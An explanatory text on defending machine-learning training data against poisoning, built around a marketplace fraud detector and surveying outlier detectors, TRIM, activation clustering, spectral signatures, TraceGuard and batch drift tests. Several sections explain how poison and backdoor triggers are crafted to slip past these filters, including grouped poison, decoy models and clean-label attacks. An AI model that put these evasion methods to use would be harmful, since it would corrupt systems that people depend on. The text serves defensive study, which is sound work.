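A listing labelled "legitimate" gets a high score if it is far from the average legitimate listing in any direction.

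The slab test looks at only one direction, the line between the two class centres:

$$s(x,y) = \left| (\mu_1 - \mu_2) \cdot (x - \mu_y) \right|$$

The reasoning is that differences along this line matter most for telling the classes apart. The accepted region for each class is the space between two parallel planes, which gives the method its name.

Another detector trains a model on all the data, without any filtering, and measures how badly it fits each record. With $\theta$ as the model's settings and $\ell$ as its training loss, the score is

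$$s(x,y) = \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

For a simple linear model this is much like the slab test, except that training determines which direction matters.

The subspace test relies on features that vary together. If expensive watches usually have longer descriptions and more photos, past listings will lie close to a flat surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. The columns of a matrix $V$ hold the main directions of that surface, and the score is the part of the record that they cannot account for:

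$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - VV^{\top}x \rVert$$

Koh and colleagues used just enough directions to leave 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained.

The last score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest record in the data, and Koh and colleagues set $k$ to 5. This test makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it works well for a category that contains several distinct groups. But it requires storing the whole baseline, and a few poisoned records placed close together get low scores because they are near each other.

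### Two listings, five scores

Suppose the marketplace uses just two features. The first measures how much a listing's text resembles past frauds, and the second measures how unusual its photo is. The legitimate class is centred at (0, 0) and the fraudulent class at (4, 0). To keep the sums simple, suppose every past listing sits exactly at one of these centres, with dozens at each.

Two new listings arrive, both labelled "legitimate". Listing A, at (0, 5), has ordinary text and a very strange photo. Listing B, at (3, 0), has text much like a fraudulent listing's and an ordinary photo.

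| Detector | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 5 | 3 |
| Slab | 0 | 12 |
| Training loss | 0 | 1.5 |
| Distance from subspace | 5 | 0 |
| Distance to 5th nearest neighbour | 5 | 1 |

The slab score of B is 4 × 3 = 12, because the centres are 4 apart and B lies 3 along the line between them. A scores 0 because it is off to the side of that line. The training loss comes from a linear model with its boundary halfway between the centres. It is zero for records well on the correct side and grows as they approach the boundary and move past it.

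With a threshold of 4 on centre distance and 10 on the slab test, centre distance flags only A and the slab test flags only B. B probably has a false label, since it is much closer to the fraudulent centre. The nearest-neighbour test still gives B a low score because this version counts neighbours with any label. A may carry a trigger in its photo, or it may be an honest listing with an odd picture.

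Running all five detectors and dropping every record that any of them flags can discard a lot of clean data. If each detector removes a different 5% of the clean data, the marketplace loses 25% of it.

### Fitting, trimming and fitting again

The training-loss test has a masking problem like that of the mean and standard deviation. The model that computes the scores was trained on the poisoned records, so it may fit them well.

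Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a method called TRIM that gets round this by repeating the fit. It is for models that predict a number, such as a price. TRIM fits the model to a random subset of the records, ranks all the records by how badly the model predicts them, keeps the best-fitting ones and fits again. It stops when the error no longer changes. With $n$ as the number of records to keep, it is looking for the model $\theta$ and the subset $I$ that together give the smallest loss:

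$$\min_{\theta,\, I} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{with } |I| = n$$

Suppose seven watches have prices of 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 200 and 200, and the last two are poison. The model predicts the average price. TRIM happens to start with 96, 100, 104 and both 200s, which average 140. The five prices closest to 140 are the genuine ones, so TRIM keeps those and the average becomes 100. The next round keeps the same five, so TRIM stops.

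Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that holds however the attacker designs the poison. If there are $\alpha$ poisoned records for each clean one, the best solution to the problem above has an error, on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the clean records, of at most

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, that is 1.25 times. TRIM can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so the guarantee does not strictly cover its output. In tests on drug doses, loan rates and house prices, though, its error was usually within 1% of the clean model's. Without a defence, the strongest attack had multiplied the error by up to 155.

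But TRIM has to be told how many records to keep. If the marketplace assumed only one poisoned watch and kept six prices, the average would settle at about 117. If it assumed four and kept three, TRIM could settle on 100, 102 and 104 and discard two honest prices along with the poisoned ones.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found the same pattern on real data. Guessing too low an amount of poison left some in, and guessing too high removed useful records. Their version, iTrim, tries a series of guesses and measures the training loss for each. The loss falls steeply while poison remains and then levels off, so iTrim picks the first guess after which the loss barely changes.

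One of their tests used data on the blood thinner warfarin, where too high a dose causes bleeding and too low a dose causes clots. The dataset came from 59 contributors, each supplying 1.7% of it on average. Adding 2% poison, about one contributor's share, raised the typical model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07 and cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by 21%. After iTrim, the error was 8.51.

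iTrim works when poison fits the model much worse than clean data does. The attack in these tests moved values to the far end of their allowed range, which makes the point where the loss levels off easy to find. Poison that fits well would not produce such a clear change.

### Using what the network has learned

Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two photos are. Moving a watch slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels, while adding a small trigger changes only a few. Several detectors therefore measure distance between representations, as SCR and SAGE do. A photo's representation is the set of internal values a trained network computes for it, and similar objects have representations that are close together.

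In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data. They then take the values from its last hidden layer for every record, reduce them to ten dimensions, and split the records with each label into two clusters. A poisoned stop sign and a normal speed-limit sign get the same label but have different internal values, because the network labels the first by recognising a stop sign with a sticker on it and the second by recognising a speed-limit sign.

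The clusters separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead was right only 59% of the time. The method also worked on road signs, and on film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end.

The clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Size is easy to check, and clean classes tend to split fairly evenly while poison forms a small group. But size could not distinguish one clean class, which split 30/70, from a poisoned class that split 29/71. A score for how well separated the clusters are also failed on that poisoned class, giving 0.09 with and without the poison. The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model classified its records. The new model mostly gave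 clean records their existing label and poisoned records the label of the class they came from.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each record a score instead of splitting the class in two. If $R(x_i)$ is a record's representation, $\bar{R}$ is the average for its class and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most, the score is

$$s(x_i) = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2.$$

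This is almost the reverse of the subspace test, which flags records that lie *off* the main directions. The reason is that a trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it. The difference between poisoned and clean records can then become the largest source of variation in the class.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, then removed 1.5 times as many images as they assumed the attacker had added. In most tests, fewer than ten poisoned images remained, and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate to roughly that of a clean model. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained. Since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the method removes images from all ten. For 250 poisoned images, that means removing 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 (7% of the clean data) are clean.

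Small amounts of poison are harder to find this way. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if their centres are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the spread of each group in any direction. A gap of $11\sigma$ is enough with 5% poison, but the proof requires more than $24\sigma$ with 1%. The method may well succeed with smaller gaps, but attackers often need very little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of computer code that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

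Other triggers never produce a gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned with correct-looking labels. The detector flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned, even though the defender knew which class to search. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that some models respond to without any poisoning. Adding images with these triggers to a clean set did not reliably raise the cluster-separation score, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones.

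### Clustering without the labels

Training a network on false labels can affect the representations used to find the poisoned data. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by learning representations from the recordings alone.

Their dataset had 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes, most of them single words such as "left" or "stop". In the main attack, the attacker took 10% of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words, added a quiet clap and relabelled them "left". The trained model classified 99.75% of test recordings from that class as "left" when they included a clap.

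The defence sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters by sound. It gives each cluster its most common label and discards any recording with a different label. A quiet clap hardly changes how a word sounds, so a relabelled recording is grouped with correctly labelled recordings of similar words, and its label differs from theirs. The defence then clusters again in a space chosen to separate the labels that survived the first round, which reduces the loss of clean data.

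This removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean recordings, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.25%. Activation clustering removed only 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data, while spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data. One likely reason these older methods did worse is that the attacker had added about 5,400 recordings to a class with fewer than 3,600 genuine ones, which made poison the majority. Both methods are designed for classes where poison is a minority.

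Thebaud and colleagues repeated the test with other words, sounds and volumes:

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet clap (main test) | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |
| Music throughout | 98.6% | 5.7% | 21% |
| Bark | 97.6% | 8.0% | 22% |
| Loud clap | 0.02% | 5.8% | 99.5% |

The defence removed over 98% of the poison in nine of the eleven attacks and never more than 8% of the clean data. It failed completely against the loud clap, probably because the clap dominated those recordings so much that they formed their own clusters, in which the false label was the most common.

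The music and bark results show that an attack can work even when few poisoned recordings remain. Removing 98.6% of about 5,400 poisoned recordings left around 75, and the attack still worked a fifth of the time. In a separate test that left a chosen number of poisoned recordings in the data, a few dozen were enough to raise the success rate sharply. Overall accuracy stayed at about 95%.

Thebaud and colleagues also tried removing recordings only from the class with the most suspicious ones. This usually cut the loss of clean data to under 0.5%. But when the attacker had poisoned only a small class, the filter picked the wrong class and left all the poison in place.

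### Comparing photos with their texts

A listing's photo and text may each look normal but not match. *TraceGuard* looks for such mismatches across a whole collection of image-text pairs. It uses public networks to represent the pairs, so the defender doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data first.

One of its six measurements takes a listing's photo, finds the ten most similar photos and checks whether their texts resemble this listing's text. If $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest photos and $e_j$ is the representation of text $j$, the measurement is

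$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_i \cdot e_j.$$

A low value means that similar photos have different texts, as would happen if somebody attached a description of a phone to pictures of watches. Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the collection, or a phrase whose removal makes the text fit its photo better. The filter combines the measurements into five rankings and looks for photo-text pairs near the top of several.

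The researchers tested the filter on 19 attacks. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, while the best of the other filters found 46.9% of the poison and removed 23% of the clean data. When models were trained on the remaining data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. In a repeat of the test, removing all the poison brought the success rate below 2%.

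The researchers also adapted three of the attacks, assuming the attacker knew the filter. For two of them, rewording the poisoned texts made no difference to detection. Altering the images as well could hide nearly all the poison of one, BadCLIP++, but its success rate without any defence then fell from 87% to 8%. Adaptation worked much better for the third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor. Using just two alternative wordings cut its detection rate from 100% to 13% and raised its success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%.

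Its results also depend heavily on the network that supplies the representations. The detection rate for BadCLIP++ was 100% with one public network and 1% with another. A defender would not know in advance which network to choose, so running the filter with two or three seems sensible, though this would flag more clean data.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule is to drop a fixed share of the records, as Koh and colleagues did with the highest-scoring 5% of each class. This wastes clean data, as described earlier, and removes too little when much of the data is poisoned. With 20% of the data poisoned by BadCLIP++, the attack still worked 98% of the time after a 5% cut.

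*TraceGuard* chooses the share from the data. It counts how many of its five rankings place each record in their top 10%, then looks for a group at the top with much higher counts than the rest. For a group containing a share $p$ of the data, let $c$ be the average count inside it minus the average outside. Among groups with a large enough $c$, the filter starts with the one that maximises

$$p\,(c - 2).$$

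Suppose the top 5% of listings average a count of 4.5 and the rest average 0.3. The result is 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11. Extending the group to the top 10% might lower its average to 3 and the average of the rest to 0.2, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The filter would start with the top 5% because its result is higher, and may then adjust the group using phrases its members share.

When 20% of the data was poisoned, this approach removed 20% of the data and cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ to 4%. But at every poisoning level tested below 5%, the filter removed 10% of the data and none of the poisoned records. A flexible threshold helps only if the poisoned records have high scores.

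A marketplace with trusted past data can set the threshold more simply. It can set aside a few thousand trusted listings, fit the description to the rest, and put the threshold at the score that 98% of the set-aside listings fall below. About 2% of clean new listings will then score above the threshold, as long as the data hasn't drifted. Because this method doesn't flag a fixed share of listings, the number flagged can rise when an attack begins.

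How low to set the threshold depends on how much harm comes from removing clean records and how much from missing poisoned ones. In the speech test without any poison, the filter removed 5.5% of the recordings and accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%. But missing a few dozen poisoned recordings could keep a backdoor working. That favours a low threshold for common kinds of record, where the remaining records can stand in for those removed.

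### When rare records look like poison

The case for a low threshold is much weaker for rare records. Suppose the marketplace's screen flags 2,000 of 100,000 clean listings, and 1,500 of those are among the 3,000 listings for antiques. The false-positive rate is only 2%, but the detector loses half its examples of honest antique listings and may start treating listings for unusual old objects as fraud.

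Similarly, *TraceGuard* removed 5–10% of the pairs in single-source collections that contained no poison, and 20% of the pairs in an unpoisoned mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of one source and only 6% of another, although both had supplied the same number of pairs. Unpoisoned pairs could also rank high on several measurements. In one clean collection, the filter removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on three or more measurements.

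A separate threshold for each category would limit the loss to about 60 of the 3,000 antiques. It wouldn't help with a rare group that has no category of its own, such as listings in a language few sellers use.

The training-loss test, like the label check against last week's detector, is particularly likely to remove new frauds. Such removals can also repeat from week to week. If the screen discards the first honest smart-ring listings, they never enter the baseline, so next week's look just as unusual. The marketplace can prevent this by having staff check a sample of the flagged listings and add the genuine ones to the baseline.

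## Poison designed to pass the outlier tests

Every outlier test accepts records within certain limits, and an attacker who knows roughly where those limits are can keep the poison inside them. Koh and colleagues measured how much harm such poison can still do. Their experiments date from 2018 and use simple models, but they directly test whether removing unusual records removes the harmful ones.

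### A test with a well-informed attacker

The defender trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and chooses between two labels according to the total. Most of the experiments used a type called a support vector machine. The attacker sees the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and adds three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The defender then fits a detector to the mixture, discards the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains the classifier on the rest.

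Koh and colleagues tested the same poison against each of the five detectors described earlier, one at a time. They scored each attack by the smallest increase in error it caused against any detector, because a real attacker may not know which one the defender uses.

Attacks that ignored the detectors did badly. One added test records with the wrong label to the training data. On Enron emails labelled as spam or legitimate, this raised the error rate by only two percentage points, even though the defender used just the centre-distance test. Koh and colleagues also confined an older attack, which improves its poison step by step, to the accepted region. It raised the error from about 3% on clean data to no more than 10%.

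### Two ways past the detectors

The nearest-neighbour test is the easiest to fool. Listing A in the earlier example, with the strange photo, scored 5 because no other listing was near it. If the attacker submits six copies, each has five others at distance zero, so all six score 0. They would still score 5 if the marketplace measured distances only to trusted past listings. Grouping the poison also helps against the training-loss and subspace tests. Fitting 30 records in one place reduces a model's total loss more than fitting a single odd one, and the subspace is more likely to tilt towards a large group.

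Class centres are harder to influence, because 3% of the records can't move an average far once the screen has ruled out extreme values. When a test uses class centres, the attacker therefore searches among the records it would accept for the most harmful ones. Listing B, labelled "legitimate" despite its suspicious text, failed the slab test with a score of 12 against a threshold of 10. If the attacker tones down the text so that its suspiciousness falls from 3 to 2.4, the slab score falls to 9.6 and the listing passes. It is still on the fraudulent side of the boundary, which lies at 2, so training on many such listings moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

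The training-loss test is awkward for attackers because its scores come from a model that the poison changes. Two of the three attacks that Koh and colleagues developed solve this with a decoy, a model that does badly on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker looks for poison that steers training towards the decoy and that the decoy fits well. If the attack works, the poisoned records have a low loss under the trained model, so the test does not flag them.

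### Why two distinct records are enough

Grouping could have weakened the poison, since the most harmful arrangement might need records spread all over the accepted region. Koh and colleagues proved that for these classifiers it does not. Training ends at the settings $\theta$ where the influences of all the records cancel out:

$$\lambda\theta + \sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla\ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \nabla\ell(\theta; x, y) = 0$$

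Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures how one record influences the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, which favours small weights. The poison affects the result only through the sum of its gradients. In a support vector machine, a record that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin contributes nothing to this sum. Any other record contributes essentially its own feature values, with a sign that depends on its label. Ten contributing poisoned records with the same label therefore have the same total gradient as ten copies of their average.

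That average also passes the screen if the accepted region for the class is convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its points. The regions for the centre-distance, slab, loss and subspace tests are all convex. One location per class is therefore enough, and the attacker needs no more records in total than before. The proof also covers logistic regression, another common linear classifier. For a support vector machine with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ locations are enough, or 90 for ten classes. The theorem assumes that the accepted region stays fixed. In practice the region shifts when the poison moves, but this usually helps the poison pass.

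Removing exact duplicates would not stop this attack, because small random changes make the records distinct while keeping them close together. On the marketplace, a search for near-duplicates might miss them too. If a detector only counts words, two listings can have identical counts without sharing any five-word sequence. The marketplace should therefore also look for tight groups in the features its detector uses.

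An email's word counts must be whole numbers, but the attack searches with fractional counts and then rounds each one at random, so that 2.3 becomes 3 30% of the time and 2 otherwise. Rounding this way preserves the average but tends to move records away from the class centre. For example, a count of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, while its rounded versions, 0 and 1, have an average square of 0.5. Koh and colleagues allowed for this extra distance during the search and repeated each rounded record two or three times to keep the poison grouped.

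### Results on four datasets

The strongest attack on each dataset gave these results with 3% poison:

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Error on clean data | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Barely changed |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
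| IMDB (good and bad film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The poison multiplied the spam filter's error rate by eight. Even 1% poison, roughly the share the marketplace's attacker controls, raised it to 13%.

The centre-distance test was essential, because without it the attacker could have placed poison arbitrarily far away and changed the model at will. The slab test reduced the error by a few percentage points, as did the loss test on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and subspace tests made no difference to the harm the attacks did.

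On Enron, stronger regularisation generally made the poison more damaging, even though it limits how much any one record can change the model. When the defender used the centre-distance test, the same poison caused more errors as regularisation increased. A heavily regularised model has trouble fitting both the clean records and the poison, so it fits the clean records less well. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss test, because it changed the trained model in ways the attacker had not planned for.

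The damage from poisoning varies widely between datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found that the best attacks all do similar damage on a given dataset, even without screening. With no screening, 3% poison raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 on Enron.

Their explanation is that a dataset resists poison when its classes are far apart, each class is compact and the accepted region is small. They measured the gap between the two class averages in the direction that most affects classification. This gap was 23% of the width of the accepted region on MNIST-1-7, but only 1% on Enron. Low error on clean data was a poor predictor of resistance to poison. After they removed the borderline emails from Enron, the classifier's error was only 0.2%, but poison raised it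 by 33 percentage points.

They then added the centre-distance and slab tests on the Enron data. The gap grew from 1% to 11% of the region's width, and the error with poison fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The tests limited what the attacker could do, but most of the damage remained.

### A limit on the damage

Testing a screen against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an upper limit on the harm that any poison inside the accepted region $\mathcal{F}$ could do. For any model $\theta$, with $n$ clean records and $\varepsilon$ poisoned records for each clean one, they compute

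$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the most that poison could add, which happens when every poisoned record is the worst one the screen accepts. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't exceed $U(\theta)$, and neither can its average loss on clean data. This is true for every $\theta$, so the defender can search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit.

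Suppose one possible fraud detector has an average loss of 0.05 on clean listings and a loss of at most 1.5 on any listing the marketplace's screen would accept. With 1% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.065. Every misclassified listing has a loss of at least 1, so the trained detector can be wrong on at most 6.5% of the clean listings. If the screen accepted listings with losses as high as 20, the limit would be 0.25, too high to be reassuring.

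Even with 30% poison, Steinhardt and his co-authors could certify that the error on the two image datasets would stay below about 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried pushed it above 4%. For the two text datasets, the certified limit was far above anything their attacks achieved, so it gave little assurance. The attacks still did serious harm on IMDB, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has thousands of features that barely help to separate the classes, and each one gives the attacker another feature to manipulate. This suggests that the marketplace should drop words that contribute little to its fraud detector.

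The low limits also depend on the defender knowing the true class centres. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centres from the poisoned data, the two image datasets were still safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, however, the attacker could move the centres and rotate the slab, so records far outside the original region passed. The error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

The calculation assumes that new data resembles the training data and that the screen removes few important clean records. It also needs clean data and a convex loss, so it does not apply to most neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing possible screens at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use. The marketplace could run it on verified past listings before choosing its thresholds.

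Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a defender with a perfect description of the clean data often could not stop an attacker from skewing its averages with records that each look typical. They think a deeper cause is that the loss function has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified records can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the defender could directly minimise the number of mistakes, an attacker with 3% of the data could add only about three percentage points to the training error. But minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, and if the defender uses a loss function with an upper limit instead, training can get stuck at a poor solution that an attacker might aim for.

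### Poison with the right labels

Even with a limit on its average error, the detector can still misclassify a particular record, such as one for a counterfeit watch that an attacker wants to pass. Clean-label poison, which needs no false labels, is well suited to such targeted attacks.

The best-documented case is in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took a public image network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. In the attack, the attacker wants the classifier to call a particular fish photo a dog. The attacker changes a picture of a dog very slightly, until the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the fish. People still see a dog and label it as one. To fit that label, the last layer has to shift its boundary, which puts the fish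 on the dog side too.

They repeated this with each of 1,099 test pictures as the target, adding one poisoned image each time. The attack succeeded every time, usually with the classifier more than 99% confident in its wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be noticed. The attack worked equally well when no pixel changed by more than 2 on a scale of 255.

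This was an easy setting for the attacker, because the last layer had more adjustable weights than training images and could fit every one of them. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers adjusted until the network again represented it like other images of its class. When the target was a bird, fifty poisoned images of dogs, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, succeeded about 60% of the time.

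The spam poison that Koh and colleagues designed passes the automatic tests, but a person might notice that its word counts don't correspond to any sensible email. Clean-label poison has the opposite weakness. The altered dog picture looks normal to a person, but its representation in the network lies among those of fish pictures. When only the last layer is retrained, comparing each picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in that representation could therefore expose it.

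In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) took 500 clean-label poisoned images and looked for the smallest subset that could make the attack succeed alone. This was about 8% of the images when the model trained from scratch and about 90% when only the last layer was retrained. The effective images did not have an unusually high loss, so a loss test missed them. But early in training, their gradients became unlike those of any other record. Repeatedly dropping such isolated records made several strong attacks much less successful and only slightly reduced accuracy. However, these were existing attacks, and the method has to run during training, after the screen has finished. Poison placed in a tight group, as in the attacks on Enron, might also escape a search for isolated records.

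### Whether real attackers could do this

The attack assumes knowledge of the training data, the test data and the model, which few attackers may have. Koh and colleagues tested part of this assumption by changing the defender's training method or loss function without telling the attacker. The poison still worked against every detector except the loss test, which now greatly reduced the harm. This is a good reason to use a loss test despite its false positives, and to keep the details of the model private.

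Other attacks require less knowledge. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) produced clean-label poison that worked on image classifiers the attacker could not see. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict numbers. Its attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and balances harm against the risk of looking unusual. The resulting poison got past three defences, including TRIM, which repeatedly refits a model to the best-fitting records. In one small example, TRIM removed several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model worse off than no defence, perhaps partly because such poison does little harm while the defences still discard good data.

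Secrecy helps more when the attacker can't work around it. Han and colleagues point out that even an attacker who knows which network SAGE uses does not know which verified images it will compare new ones with. The defender usually picks these after the poison has arrived, so the attacker can only aim at what clean and poisoned images typically look like. The marketplace could gain the same advantage by choosing its verified listings at random after each batch closes. But Steinhardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy alone, since a determined attacker can often learn how a system works.

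The simplicity of linear models is a weaker objection. Suya and colleagues note that such models are still competitive in malware detection and recommendation, and that Amazon's SageMaker service trains them on top of existing image networks. The attack that needed only one altered dog image targeted a model trained in this last way. Some attacks are less predictable on larger models, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that poison designed for a neural network may fail if training starts from a different random seed. Yet *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random starting values, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the defences they tested generally did worse with neural networks than with linear models. For language models, Draganov and colleagues built poison that survives many kinds of data filtering.

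The strongest reply is that each check makes attacks harder. Poison that has to look ordinary does less harm per record, so the attacker needs more of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding more may be easy when the data comes from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw. It is harder on the marketplace, because extra listings need believable seller accounts. Computing time is not much of an obstacle. One of the attacks that Koh and colleagues designed took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the spam filter's error to 17%.

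Extra checks help most when they measure different things. The nearest-neighbour and subspace tests added nothing to the other detectors on the datasets above. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses two checks to protect a text-summarising model. One is a filter that looks for training records with an unusual influence on the model, and the other examines the finished model. When the attacker spread the poison across records with high and low influence, the filter's detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The check on the finished model still identified every poisoned model, but their average score was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold of 7.5.

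## Comparing new batches with past ones, and attacks that shift the baseline slowly

Poisoned records can each pass every individual check and still change the overall make-up of a batch. A batch test, which compares the make-up of a new batch with that of earlier ones, can reveal this change but not which records caused it.

### Three measures of change

For a field with a fixed list of values, such as the category, the simplest measure is the largest change in any value's share. If $p_i$ is the share of past listings in category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of new ones, the measure is

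$$d = \max_i |q_i - p_i|.$$

The L-infinity distance between two batches is the largest change in any category's share. If phones rise from 12% of listings to 15% and no other category's share changes by more than that, the distance is 0.03. TensorFlow Data Validation, a Google tool, uses this distance to compare each batch with the one before and warns the user when it exceeds a threshold. According to TensorFlow's guide, finding the right threshold usually takes experimentation and knowledge of the data.

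This measure treats a rise from 12% to 13% in the same way as a rise from 0.01% to 1.01%, though the second is much stranger. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes such proportions into account. It compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two batches have no category in common. Suppose the attacker puts all 1,000 listings into a category that normally holds 10% of the 100,000. The largest change is 0.9 percentage points and the divergence is 0.00016. If the listings go into a category that normally gets ten a week, the largest change is only slightly higher, at 1.0 points, but the divergence is 0.0047, about 30 times as high.

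Google's tool uses an approximate version of this divergence for numerical fields. For prices, the calculation usually involves sorting them into bands, and the result depends on where the bands begin and end. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. If $F(x)$ is the share of listings that cost $x$ or less, the test looks for the price at which the old and new shares differ most:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{past}}(x)|$$

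If 40% of past watches cost 100 or less and 55% of the new ones do, $D$ is at least 0.15.

### How far a little poison can move a batch

Suppose a share $e$ of the new batch is poison and the rest has the same mix as past data. If $r_i$ is the share of the poison that falls in category $i$, then

$$q_i = (1-e)\,p_i + e\,r_i, \quad \text{so} \quad q_i - p_i = e\,(r_i - p_i).$$

Both $r_i$ and $p_i$ lie between 0 and 1, so no category's share can change by more than $e$. The same reasoning limits $D$ to $e$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $e$ either. A threshold above one percentage point will therefore never catch an attacker who supplies 1% of the listings, unless the clean data also changes.

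With a lower threshold, the result depends on where the attacker puts the listings. Putting them all in a category that holds 10% of the data moves its share by 0.9 points. If the share varied only by chance, its standard deviation in a batch of 100,000 would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00095,$$

or about 0.095 points. The change is more than nine times as large, so it would be hard to miss. But if the attacker spreads the listings over the categories in the usual proportions, then $r_i = p_i$ and nothing moves.

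Similarly, for prices, when both batches contain 100,000 listings, chance alone pushes $D$ above about 0.006 only 5% of the time. The attacker shifts $D$ by almost 0.01 if they price all 1,000 listings below everything else on the site, but by only 0.005 if they use the median price. To stay hidden, though, the attacker has to match past data in every field that the marketplace tests. A phrase that appears in 1,000 new listings and in no old ones would stand out in a count of phrases, even if the categories and prices looked normal.

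Real data also changes for reasons other than chance. Suppose the share of watches normally moves by about a point from week to week because of holidays and sales. The attacker's 0.9-point shift would then look normal, while a test that allows only for chance would raise an alarm nearly every Monday. The marketplace would do better to base its threshold on how much each share moved from week to week over the past year.

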